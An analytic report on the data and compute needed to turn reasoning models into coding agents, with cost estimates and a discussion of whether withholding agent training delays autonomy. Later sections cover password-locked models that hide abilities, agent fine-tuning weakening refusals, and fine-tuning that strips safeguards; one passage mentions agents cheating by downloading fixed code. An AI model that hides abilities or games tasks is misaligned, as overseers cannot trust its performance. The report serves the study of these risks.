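| Version of the model | SWE-bench Verified, shorter fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified, full | Multilingual, full | Terminal-Bench 2.0, full |
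|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 57.1% | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Mid-trained without trajectories | 56.1% | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| Mid-trained with trajectories | 57.9% | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Mid-training without trajectories added 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, which could easily be noise because each result comes from a single training run. Including trajectories, which made up about a tenth of the data, added another 3.0 points, most of the total gain.

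The ASAP study left open whether its model improved in the third pretraining stage because of the trajectories or the longer context. This result points to the trajectories, since both of NVIDIA's mid-trained copies had the longer context and only the one with trajectories clearly improved. It isn't decisive, because the fine-tuning also used long sequences and could have taught the copy without mid-training to handle them.

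The copy without mid-training is the most relevant to a developer thinking of withholding agent training, because it became good at fixing bugs despite having seen almost no agent interactions in pretraining. After the shorter fine-tuning it reached 57.1%, within a point of the best copy, though on SWE-bench Multilingual it was 8 points behind at that stage.

But 33 billion tokens is 10,000 times the size of LIMI's dataset and about 300 times the 110 million tokens that *daVinci-Dev* counted in SWE-smith's 5,016 trajectories. The paper gives no scores for smaller amounts, so most of the gain could have come in the first billion tokens or been spread over all 33 billion.

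NVIDIA's recipe also differs from *daVinci-Dev*'s in how it treats tool output. *daVinci-Dev* trained its model to predict tool output as well as the agent's own actions. When NVIDIA tried this in mid-training, with an earlier version of the fine-tuning data, the score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 37.8% to 27.5%.

### Harder tests keep improving

The team repeated the experiment on Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, and added the 2026 DeepSWE benchmark of long coding tasks.

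| Mid-training | Fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 billion tokens | 71.3% | 52.1% | 6.4% |
| None | 100 billion tokens | 72.9% | 53.9% | 11.7% |
| 280 billion tokens | 33 billion tokens | 72.1% | 52.2% | 12.4% |
| 280 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | 74.3% | 51.8% | 15.7% |

Tripling the fine-tuning added only 1.6 points on SWE-bench Verified but nearly doubled the score on long tasks. A developer who tested only on SWE-bench Verified might have stopped at 33 billion tokens, with an agent that still failed 94% of the long tasks. This is the best evidence that large training recipes raise the ceiling on performance. However, mid-training didn't help on SWE-bench Pro, where the mid-trained model scored 2 points lower.

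NVIDIA extended the smaller model's mid-training to 500 billion tokens, which raised its scores by 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, 3.5 on Pro and 7.0 on Multilingual. Most of the gain on Verified and Pro came in the first 100 billion tokens, while Multilingual kept rising to the end. In *daVinci-Dev*, the advantage from mid-training shrank to 1.6 points once the demonstrations were plentiful and good. NVIDIA's gains were larger and remained after far more fine-tuning, so mid-training can apparently raise the best achievable performance on ordinary bug fixes, but not by much.

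Pass@3 rose along with pass@1 after mid-training, and the NVIDIA team argues from this that mid-training lets the model solve more problems as well as making it more reliable. But better reliability alone also raises pass@3, so three attempts are too few to show that the model can solve more problems.

Some of the improvement clearly comes from better reliability. Without mid-training, 91 of 2,193 runs on SWE-bench Pro failed because the agent filled its context window, compared with 13 after mid-training on 500 billion tokens. If the 78 runs that no longer failed this way succeeded at the average rate, they would account for about 1.3 of the 3.5 points gained.

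### Breadth across scaffolds and tools

Open-weight developers don't control which scaffold their users choose. NVIDIA tested the fully fine-tuned smaller model in OpenHands and five other scaffolds, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| Version of the model | OpenHands | Average of the five others |
|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 59.7% | 45.8% |
| Mid-trained without trajectories | 60.5% | 47.8% |
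| Mid-trained with trajectories | 63.5% | 59.0% |

Mid-training with trajectories added 13 points outside OpenHands, more than three times what it added inside. Without mid-training, the model was still fairly brittle after fine-tuning on 430,000 trajectories from several scaffolds, scoring 42.1% in Codex. The team didn't try trajectories from a single scaffold, so variety may matter less than having more agent data. But the Qwen3-Coder-Next report found that trajectories from one scaffold transfer poorly to others.

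DeepSeek ran into a similar limit with tools. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it built 1,827 artificial environments, each with its own tools and tasks. In one, the agent plans a three-day trip in which the hotel's price changes how much it may spend on meals. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning only on these tasks to a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. The model's scores rose substantially on three outside benchmarks of tool use, one on customer service and two on operating software services.

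An earlier model, V3.2-Exp, had reinforcement learning only on coding and search, and did no better on those three benchmarks than the model with supervised fine-tuning alone. Practice at two kinds of agent work didn't carry over to a third, so the need to cover many kinds is a strong reason to train on so much more. The two models came from separate training runs, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it counts against the idea that an agent has one general skill that any small dataset will bring out.

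Developers of search agents also train heavily before fine-tuning. AgentFounder, which the NVIDIA paper cites, found that continued pretraining improves these agents. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an open-weight search agent that Alibaba built with agentic mid-training and post-training, using automatically generated data at every stage.

### Cheap tests of a base model mislead

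Fully fine-tuning a base model to find out whether it will make a good agent takes a lot of compute, so NVIDIA looked for tests that could predict this with less. In one test, LoCoDiff, the model must reconstruct the final version of a file from its edit history. Another measures how well the model completes a line of code that depends on other files. Two more measure how well it predicts unseen code and the decisive actions in agent runs.

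All four measures improved with mid-training, but none tracked the scores after fine-tuning closely enough to guide the recipe. A model can evidently do well on LoCoDiff, for example, without the other skills an agent needs. After a run of only 10 billion tokens, half of them edit data, the model reconstructed 29.8% of the files exactly, while the full recipe reached 26.8% after 500 billion tokens.

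The team therefore judged each recipe by fine-tuning on it, and used the shorter run of 33 billion tokens as a quick check. The ASAP method might do better than these proxies because it runs the base model as an agent, but its ranking has been compared with fine-tuned scores for only four models.

### DeepSeek before and after agent training

DeepSeek's models offer a rough before-and-after comparison. R1 had strong reasoning but little agent training. V3.2, released in December 2025, comes from the same family of weights by way of V3.1, and DeepSeek trained it extensively as an agent.

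DeepSeek trained six specialist models from a shared base, three for reasoning and programming and three for agent work in coding, search and general tool use. It trained each specialist with large-scale reinforcement learning, then used it to generate training data for the final model. The final model then went through thousands more steps of reinforcement learning. The agent tasks included 50,275 for search, 24,667 for coding, 5,908 for a code interpreter and 4,417 in the artificial environments. The computing budget for post-training exceeded 10% of the budget for pretraining.

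DeepSeek's full training recipe was enormous, but getting the agent started took much less and looks like elicitation. DeepSeek had examples of long reasoning without tools and of tool use without long reasoning. To combine them, its researchers wrote a prompt telling the model to call tools while it reasoned. The model managed this only occasionally, but that gave reinforcement learning some successes to build on.

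On SWE-bench Verified, R1 scored 49.2% and V3.2 scored 73.1%. Agent training can't take credit for the whole 24 points, because much else changed:

- R1 ran in Agentless, while V3.2 chose its own steps in an agent scaffold.
- V3.2 had about 946 billion tokens of continued pretraining to adapt it to a cheaper attention mechanism, on top of whatever V3.1 had added.
- V3.2 also had more reinforcement learning on mathematics and other reasoning.
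- R1 discarded its earlier reasoning when a new message arrived, while V3.2 keeps it from one tool call to the next.
- V3.2 is almost a year newer, so its training data may contain more of the benchmark's original fixes.

A comparison within V3.2 avoids most of these problems. Users can switch its long reasoning off, and DeepSeek tested it both ways.

| Benchmark | Long reasoning off | Long reasoning on |
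|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, in Claude Code | 37.1% | 46.4% |
| MCP-Mark (operating software services) | 26.5% | 38.0% |
| Tool-Decathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 25.6% | 35.2% |

The agent has practiced fixing bugs so much that it hardly needs long reasoning to do it. Long reasoning helps it much more on MCP-Mark and Tool-Decathlon, whose tools and environments were absent from its reinforcement learning. Strong reasoning may therefore reduce the need for agent training most where the tools are new, an effect that would not show up in tests on SWE-bench Verified.

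Another DeepSeek model, V3.2-Speciale, would allow a much better comparison. Its reinforcement learning used only reasoning data, and it performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 mathematics and informatics olympiads. DeepSeek published its scores on mathematics, programming and science but not on agent tasks. Comparing it with V3.2 on agent tasks would remove most of the differences listed above. Fine-tuning it on a few hundred trajectories would come close to the experiment this field lacks.

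Later DeepSeek models don't continue the comparison because they have new architectures and new pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models pretrained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek again trained specialists, including one for agent work, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In September 2026 the company released V4.1-Flash, whose gains DeepSeek (2026) credits to both new pretraining methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning. An October update improved reasoning, coding, agent tasks and visual understanding, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026). Agent training may have contributed a lot to these releases, but their scores don't isolate its effect.

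### A strong agent after 6.33 billion tokens

*No Second Run* (2026), published in November by the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI, seems to provide evidence to the contrary. Its model, 801-30B-A3B, became a strong agent after supervised fine-tuning on 6.33 billion tokens, with no reinforcement learning. The data consisted of about 2 billion tokens each of mathematics, science and code, plus a little instruction-following. The published breakdown lists no agent trajectories.

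| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 20.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 69.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.7% | 45.3% |
| 801-30B-A3B after light fine-tuning | 69.0% | 48.3% |

The three Qwen models went through Alibaba's full post-training. The oldest has the same architecture as 801-30B-A3B and is another reasoning model that performs poorly as an agent.

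801-30B-A3B got its agent training earlier, during pretraining, where trajectories made up 15% of the last 200 billion tokens, or about 30 billion. To produce them, the developers turned 220,000 pull requests into working tasks and had open-weight models attempt them in nine scaffolds. About 2 million attempts yielded 1.1 million usable trajectories, after the developers removed runs in which the agent cheated, for instance by downloading an already fixed version of the code. They had about 134 billion tokens of agent data available, more than they used in that stage.

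If the published breakdown is complete, the model learned to act during pretraining, and the fine-tuning only made that ability usable. The 6.33 billion tokens are therefore a poor measure of how much training a strong agent needs. The same fine-tuning probably wouldn't produce the same result in a model that hadn't trained on those 30 billion tokens.

The same paper includes a direct test of this, with 801-30B-A3B and the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B fine-tuned on the same data. After 30 steps, the first scored 27.0% on SWE-bench Pro and the second scored zero. After 1,922 steps, they scored 43.4% and 8.8%. The researchers fitted each learning curve with

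$$s(N) = b + k \log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

where $s(N)$ is the score after $N$ steps, $N_0$ is the number of steps at the first test, $b$ is the fitted score at that point and $k$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in training. The slope $k$ was 9.2 points for 801-30B-A3B and 5.0 for Qwen3. At 5 points per tenfold increase, Qwen3 would need millions of times as much of this data to catch up, so in practice it would need better data or more pretraining.

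It is unclear whether the data in this comparison included agent trajectories, because the researchers describe such tests as using data from the domain each test measures. Either Qwen3 learned very little from agent trajectories, or training on mathematics, science and single-turn programming wasn't enough to make it an agent. Other data works better on this family of models. Training on Ahmad and colleagues' trajectories more than doubled the Instruct version's score on SWE-bench Verified.

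### Efficiency and competition

Large recipes also make agents faster to improve and run. NVIDIA ran 20 steps of reinforcement learning on its fine-tuned models. The mid-trained model wrote 12% less text per attempt and broke the required format about a tenth as often, so each attempt took roughly 15% less time. NVIDIA and several other groups have also found that very long supervised fine-tuning can reduce the gains from later reinforcement learning, which helps explain why developers put so much data into mid-training instead of extending fine-tuning.

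These savings are modest, and mid-training can make a model worse at other tasks. At the learning rate NVIDIA chose for its smaller model, 100 billion tokens of mid-training lowered the base model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 79.7% to 61.7%. A lower learning rate nearly avoided this loss but improved agent performance less.

Agents are also a large market for companies that sell access to their models. An agent rereads the same files and instructions at every step, and DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash to make this cheap. Franzen (2026) reports in VentureBeat that text the model has already processed costs $0.003 per million tokens off-peak, a fiftieth of the price of new text. The weights are free to download and licensed for commercial use, so other companies can sell access to the model too.

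Competing open-weight models improve quickly. In DeepSeek's comparison of December 2025, V3.2 scored 46.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 35.7%. By the release of V4 in 2026, the largest DeepSeek model scored 67.9%, Kimi K2.6 scored 66.7% and GLM-5.1 scored 63.5%, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. When rivals are this close, a few points can decide which model customers choose, so a company may pay for hundreds of billions of training tokens to gain them. Someone who wants an agent for one scaffold and one kind of task doesn't have this reason to spend as much.

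## What would it cost someone who holds the weights?

Someone who wants one working agent can build on weights, data and software that others have already paid for. The cost depends on which inputs are free, which must be rented, and which are hard to get.

| Input | Availability in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Weights | Public: many strong reasoning models are free to download |
| Trajectories | Public in the hundreds of thousands for fixing bugs, scarcer for other work |
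| A teacher model | Public weights, or rented by the token through an online service |
| Environments with automatic checks | Public for fixing bugs, though often with faulty tests; scarce for most other work |
| Computing power | Rented by the hour, in short supply |
| Skill | Scarce, though published code replaces part of it |

A developer with a strong reasoning model could train it on thousands of free demonstrations and gain almost nothing. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 4,776 of the public SWE-smith trajectories. It then solved about 25% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 24.4% before the training. The older Qwen2.5-32B reached 32.6% with data from the same collection.

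Environments matter mostly for reinforcement learning, since imitating finished trajectories requires none. Yang and colleagues built a system for Kimi-Dev that can run more than 10,000 environments at once.

The price of computing power changes faster than that of any other input. An H100, the NVIDIA GPU that many of these studies used, rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The newer H200 cost $6.88 an hour, after rising 14.7% in a week. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of GPU rental companies, said in September that "GPU supply has gone to zero". A few GPUs for a few days are presumably easier to find than hundreds for a month.

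### Pricing one fine-tuning run

Kimi-Dev is a good worked example because, at 72 billion parameters, it is large for a model that an outsider might fine-tune. Yang and colleagues trained it on 5,016 public trajectories, which they count as about 0.4 billion tokens. That count probably includes padding or repeated passes, which also use compute.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to process the token and four to work out how the weights should change. The total is

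$$6 \times (72 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{20}$$

An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the usual precision, but real training reaches only part of that speed. At 40% utilization, the job takes about 430,000 seconds, or 120 hours, and costs about $350 at $2.95 an hour.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 an hour for completed H100 rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The same job would cost about $330 at the completed-rental price and $420 at the advertised one.

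A single H100 couldn't do this job because the weights alone take up 144 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and the card has 80 gigabytes of memory. Thirty-two cards could finish in about four hours, using the same total number of GPU-hours.

SERA's costs suggest that the estimate is too low. Shen and colleagues spent $0.056 on training per trajectory, or 0.028 hours of an H100 at the $2 an hour they assumed. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model for three passes on trajectories of up to about 32,000 tokens. Even if every trajectory were that long, the formula would give only 0.013 hours. Real training took at least twice as long, partly because the formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the trajectory. The Kimi-Dev run would more realistically cost about $750.

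That still leaves out the cost of making the demonstrations. Shen and colleagues put the cost of generating one SWE-smith trajectory at $0.47 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher. At that rate, 5,016 trajectories cost about $2,300, several times as much as the training. A trajectory from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, cost less than $0.04 through its developer's online service, or about $180 for the whole set. Discarded teacher runs would add to both totals.

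Mid-training is far more expensive than fine-tuning. Kimi-Dev's took about 150 billion tokens, roughly 370 times as many as its fine-tuning. By the same formula, that is 45,000 H100-hours, or about $134,000. Downloading the finished weights avoids this cost. Starting from the raw base model and skipping mid-training also avoids it, but produces a weaker agent.

Failed runs are the hardest cost to estimate. Ten attempts at the $750 run would cost $7,500, and a beginner might need more.

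### SERA's cheap demonstrations

SERA, which the Allen Institute for AI released in January 2026, has the most detailed public cost breakdown of any cheap coding agent. Shen and colleagues saved money mainly by not running tests on their demonstrations.

Their method uses two runs of the teacher model:

1. The teacher receives working code, a randomly chosen function and a vague claim that something nearby is wrong. There is usually no such bug, so the teacher may add a missing check, correct the documentation or tidy the code.
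2. The teacher turns its change into a written request, in the style of a real bug report.
3. In a fresh run, the teacher sees only that request and tries to make the same change.
4. A program compares the two patches line by line.

If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the sets of changed lines in the two patches, the overlap is

$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

If the first patch changes ten lines and the second reproduces six of them, $r$ is 0.6. The method works on any project, even one without tests.

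Shen and colleagues then found that even this check added little. In experiments with up to 7,400 trajectories, models trained on trajectories with no overlap did about as well as models trained on perfect matches. They report no statistically significant difference, but the result was close to significant ($p = 0.066$) with only three runs per setting, so they could easily have missed a difference of a point or two. The result does show that correct fixes aren't essential at this scale, as Han's comparison of successful and failed runs also suggested.

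The table gives their measured costs for Qwen3-32B with GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher, including data and training. "Rented hardware" means running the teacher on rented H100s, and "online service" means paying the teacher's developer by the token.

| Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | Cost with rented hardware | Cost with online service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.4% | – | – |
| 400 | 33.5% | $75 | $37 |
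| 1,500 | 38.9% | $280 | $138 |
| 3,000 | 39.7% | $560 | $275 |
| 7,400 | 44.0% | $1,382 | $679 |
| 16,000 | 46.6% | $2,987 | $1,469 |

The first 400 trajectories added 9 points for less than $100. At November's hardware price, the figures in the "rented hardware" column would be nearly 50% higher, which is still cheap. Alibaba had already post-trained the model used here, and Shen and colleagues chose it partly because it was good at calling tools. A reasoning model that had never learned to call tools might need more data.

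The paper's headline cost of $2,000, or 40 days of one H100, doesn't cover the best SERA model. That model scored 49.5% after training on 25,224 trajectories from a stronger teacher, GLM-4.6. At the paper's rate of $0.17 per trajectory, those trajectories would have cost about $4,300.

Projections beyond the measured range are much less reliable. The projected cost of matching Devstral-Small-2, a Mistral coding model that scored 50.0% in the same tests, is $15,000 with rented hardware in one appendix and $47,000 in another. Both projections appear to assume the same teacher.

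### Matching the teacher on one project

A company may need only an agent that knows its own code. To test this, Shen and colleagues generated roughly 50,000 trajectories for each of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, without using the benchmark's bug reports, and trained a model on 8,000 of them per project. They report a cost of $1,300 for those 8,000, but their rate per trajectory implies about $1,500.

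| Project | Specialized 32B model | Teacher, GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Django (231 tasks) | 52.2% | 51.2% |
| Sympy (75 tasks) | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| Sphinx (44 tasks) | 37.1% | 43.5% |

Shen and colleagues have low confidence that the student matched its teacher, because the error bars overlap. Both models also had a context limit of 32,000 tokens. With 64,000, the teacher led by 2 points on Django, 8 on Sympy and 13 on Sphinx.

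Specialized data helped on Django, where a model trained on 10,000 general trajectories scored only 45.6%. On Sympy the general model scored 48.9%, the same as the teacher. All three projects are public and were probably in the student's pretraining data, so a private project might need more demonstrations, or benefit more from them.

### The cost of finding the recipe

The price of the final run is a small part of what it took to develop the method. Dettmers, one of SERA's developers, says a team of five, with 32 GPUs and later 96, tried and dropped two other ways of generating data. In one, they taught the model to search code and edit it as separate skills. Five hundred examples made an 8-billion-parameter model almost as good as frontier models at searching, but editing needed so many more that training on whole tasks was simpler.

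Renting 32 H100s for six months at $2.95 an hour would cost about $410,000, roughly 200 times the headline figure. The paper's statistics cover 234 evaluation runs. Anyone who follows the published recipe avoids nearly all of this, because the team released its code, its models and more than 200,000 trajectories.

The skill required also seems within reach of a small team. The project's lead researcher had never worked on coding agents when he joined, less than a year before the release. But Shen and colleagues warn that slight differences in how a scaffold formats tool results can send SERA into loops. They had to write a translation program before it worked properly in Claude Code, and even then it sometimes tried to call a submission tool that didn't exist there.

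### Dependence on a teacher

Most of the cheap results in this field come from imitating a model that is already a strong agent. SERA's cost of a few thousand dollars covers imitating GLM-4.5-Air or GLM-4.6, but not training those models. The costs of the other demonstration sets also exclude training the models that produced them, including Claude in SWE-smith and GLM-5.2 in NVIDIA's recipe.

These teachers are no longer hard to get. In 2025, Yang and colleagues listed several open-weight agents that solved more than 60% of SWE-bench Verified, including Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has only 20 billion parameters. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model.

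An open-weight teacher may even be better than a closed one for training a reasoning model. Companies that sell access to closed models often hide the full chain of thought, so a student can copy only the actions and a summary of the reasoning. Shen and colleagues removed the reasoning from 4,200 GLM-4.5-Air trajectories and kept the tool calls. The trained model's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%, slightly below Qwen3-32B's score before training. The 23.0% comes from a single run, but the drop is far too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

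Their comparison of teachers supports the same conclusion. The student scored 30.0% after training on about 4,800 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 38.5% after training on about 4,900 from GLM-4.5-Air, although Shen and colleagues rate the two teachers as similarly capable. GLM-4.6 is a much stronger agent than GLM-4.5-Air, but its demonstrations helped more only in the larger training sets. On a small budget, full reasoning in the demonstrations seems to matter more than the best teacher.

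Anyone who can run an open-weight teacher already has a working agent, which limits what this kind of training adds. The student is cheaper to run, since SERA needs one H100 while GLM-4.5-Air needs eight, or two when compressed. The student can also specialize in one project, but on general tasks it was a slightly weaker agent than its teacher. None of SERA's experiments shows that a few thousand dollars can produce a better agent than those already available for download. That would take a student that reasoned better than its teacher to begin with, and SERA's student, Qwen3-32B, started out as the weaker model.

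### Paying for training without a teacher

Reinforcement learning requires no teacher but uses far more computing power. Training the DeepSWE agent took 9,180 H100-hours, which would cost about $27,000 at November's price. SkyRL-Agent, which reached 39.4% from the same starting model, took 4,601 hours, or about $13,600. Golubev and colleagues used 128 H200s, which would now rent for about $21,000 a day. The short run by Zhang and colleagues took at most 401 GPU-hours, or about $1,200 if the GPUs were H100s, but it started from a model that was already a good agent.

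Shen and colleagues say SERA reaches SkyRL-Agent's score for a 26th of the cost, based on a fitted curve that puts SERA at 39.4% for $352. In the measured runs, SERA scored 38.9% at $280 and 39.7% at $560, so the saving could be closer to 16-fold. Neither estimate includes the cost of training SERA's teacher.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Agent fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests, even when the training data contains none. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned several chat models on ordinary web and programming tasks. They then gave the models harmful tasks and counted how many each one completed or refused. These are the results of the programming test:

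| Model | Completed, before | Completed, after | Refused, before | Refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4% | 66.1% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 63.3% | 72.4% | 13.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 86.0% | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.1% | 42.0% | 40.1% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2% | 77.8% | 19.9% | 3.2% |

A better agent succeeds more often at all tasks, so completing more harmful ones doesn't by itself show weaker safeguards. The refusal rate is more informative, and on this test it fell for all five models, though only slightly for GPT-4o-mini. Results on the web test are less consistent. All three open-weight models completed at least twice as many harmful tasks after training, but only Llama's refusal rate fell, from 31.8% to 7.9%. GLM and Qwen rarely refused before training and refused slightly more often afterwards.

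The first few words of a response seem to strongly affect whether the model refuses. Before training, every refusal Llama gave on the web test began with "I cannot". Agent demonstrations nearly always begin by starting the task, so training on them makes such openings more likely and refusals less likely.

Hahm and colleagues' remedy is to add a short text at the start of each response. Inserting "I can't" made the Llama agent refuse every harmful web task, but it cut success on harmless ones from 22.4% to 10.3%. They therefore had a language model propose 100 openings over 20 rounds and kept the one that best combined refusing harmful tasks with completing harmless ones. On average, this raised refusals of harmful tasks by 68 points on the web and 45 in programming, and lowered performance on harmless ones by 1.8%.

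The added text protects a developer who wants a safe agent and controls the program that runs it, but anyone who runs the weights themselves can leave the text out. The open-weight models in the study were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a strong reasoning model might keep more of its refusals or lose them in a different way.

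## Does withholding agent training prevent autonomy or only delay it?

Suppose a developer withholds agent training from a strong reasoning model and then releases it. The argument that this only delays autonomy goes like this:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further.
2. A small amount of training restores the missing skill.
3. The demonstrations, teachers and environments for that training already exist.
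4. Withholding therefore buys only the time that someone needs to do the work.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but each of them is much safer for some models and tasks than for others.

### Who is able to fine-tune the model?

The argument doesn't apply directly to a closed model. Customers can't change its weights, so its developer could keep it a poor agent for years, as long as nobody steals the weights.

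Customers can still write their own scaffold, and a better scaffold alone raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite about tenfold. Some companies also sell a fine-tuning service that trains a private copy of the model on examples the customer uploads. The FireAct researchers made GPT-3.5 a better search agent with about $10 of fine-tuning. A company could refuse uploads that look like trajectories, but screening isn't reliable in general. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that several published demonstrations of harmful fine-tuning went through such services. A developer who wants a closed model to stay a weak agent would do better not to offer fine-tuning.

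Other people can fine-tune an open-weight model even if its developer withheld agent training. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

The best objection is that most people who download a very large model can't fine-tune it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, builds on a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). At 16-bit precision, 3 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 75 H100s before any training began.

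Once one group does the agent training and publishes the result, everyone else can download a finished agent. The delay therefore lasts until the first group does both, and it hardly matters how many others can't afford the hardware.

### How much training does the missing skill take?

There is good evidence that training a model to fix bugs as an agent takes few demonstrations and little money. SERA's first 400 trajectories added 9 points for less than $100, and Kimi-Dev's earlier training reduced the number of demonstrations it needed by a factor of about 48.

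However, these models already had some agent training before fine-tuning. SERA's starting model was already good at calling tools, Kimi-Dev's mid-training included simulated agent runs, and LIMI started from a working agent. A developer who kept agent data out of every stage would release a weaker starting point than any of these.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is the closest available test, because its pretraining included almost no agent interactions. Without mid-training, it reached 57.1% on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on 33 billion tokens. That is a lot of data, but the model uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, so the standard estimate of the computation is

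$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{10}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{20}$$

At 40% utilization this takes about 420 H100-hours, or $1,200 at November's rental price. The actual cost would probably be several times higher, because long trajectories and models of this type use GPUs less efficiently. The demonstrations would cost more than the training. At the $0.04 or so that SERA paid per trajectory, NVIDIA's full set of 430,000 would cost about $17,000, and a stronger teacher or longer runs could multiply that several times. Even then, a small company could afford it, at least with a small model.

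*No Second Run* provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Its model, which saw agent trajectories during pretraining, performed far better than a Qwen3 base model after the same fine-tuning. Leaving trajectories out of pretraining might therefore create a gap that ordinary fine-tuning closes very slowly, although the two models differ in much more than agent data.

The model trained on pre-1931 text learned to fix only a few bugs from 100,000 demonstrations, but it is a weaker counterexample because it started with almost no knowledge of programming. A developer who withholds only agent training leaves the model's programming knowledge in place.

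The evidence has a more serious gap on long tasks. Without mid-training, NVIDIA's larger model did well on SWE-bench Verified after the shorter fine-tuning but failed 94% of the long tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. Withholding agent training could therefore keep limiting agents on long projects after it stops limiting them on short repairs.

Yet most of that weakness had little to do with withheld data, since even the version with mid-training and the longer fine-tuning failed 84% of those tasks. The version without mid-training also improved with more fine-tuning, and nothing suggests it had reached a limit. Complete agent training might let a new model work on a project for a full day, but nobody knows how much of that ability a smaller substitute would restore.

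### A world without teachers

The supply of demonstrations looks secure today. Outsiders can download hundreds of thousands of bug-fixing trajectories and several open-weight agents that could produce more.

If every strong developer withheld agent training from now on, existing agents would still be available, so the newest reasoning models would have older and weaker agents to imitate. Imitation alone might then make a new model act like an old one.

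In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to use certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden abilities by fine-tuning the models without the password.

A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover a hidden ability completely. Training on one hidden ability could also bring back others, even some locked with a different password. When the researchers could grade answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often recovered the ability too. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations, which is a problem for anyone whose model is already better than every available teacher.

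A password-locked model has the ability by construction, so these results apply only to the part of agent skill a strong reasoner already has. They don't show that a few examples can teach a skill the model never learned.

For that harder case, outsiders could use reinforcement learning without a teacher, as Together AI did for the DeepSWE agent. The method needs a model that sometimes succeeds, which may be possible even without agent data. Qin and colleagues' model solved about 10% of SWE-bench Verified with ASAP's borrowed openings before any agent data was deliberately added to its training. That success rate is probably high enough for reinforcement learning to start.

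If every developer withheld agent training, software agents would probably return fairly soon, but agents for other professions would take longer because programs can't grade much of their work. Tests can check a bug fix, but there is no equivalent for a negotiation or most laboratory work, and few public environments exist for office tasks. Delaying agents even this much would require every capable developer to cooperate, including the many that now compete on agent benchmarks.

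### Filtering out the knowledge

Developers can limit a model by leaving an ability out of its training. Researchers have also looked for ways to make the missing ability hard to restore. Their goal is tamper resistance, a restriction that survives a lot of fine-tuning by people who want to remove it.

The most encouraging results come from filtering pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, aiming to produce models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They tested for this knowledge with questions about related but less dangerous biology.

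Their filter first searched every document for a list of specialist terms. The simplest version removed any document with at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a gentler version, a small language model rechecked flagged documents during the last part of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model, and the researchers found no damage to the model's abilities outside biology.

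They then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models were substantially resistant through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They also still lacked the knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text. The same text quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material.

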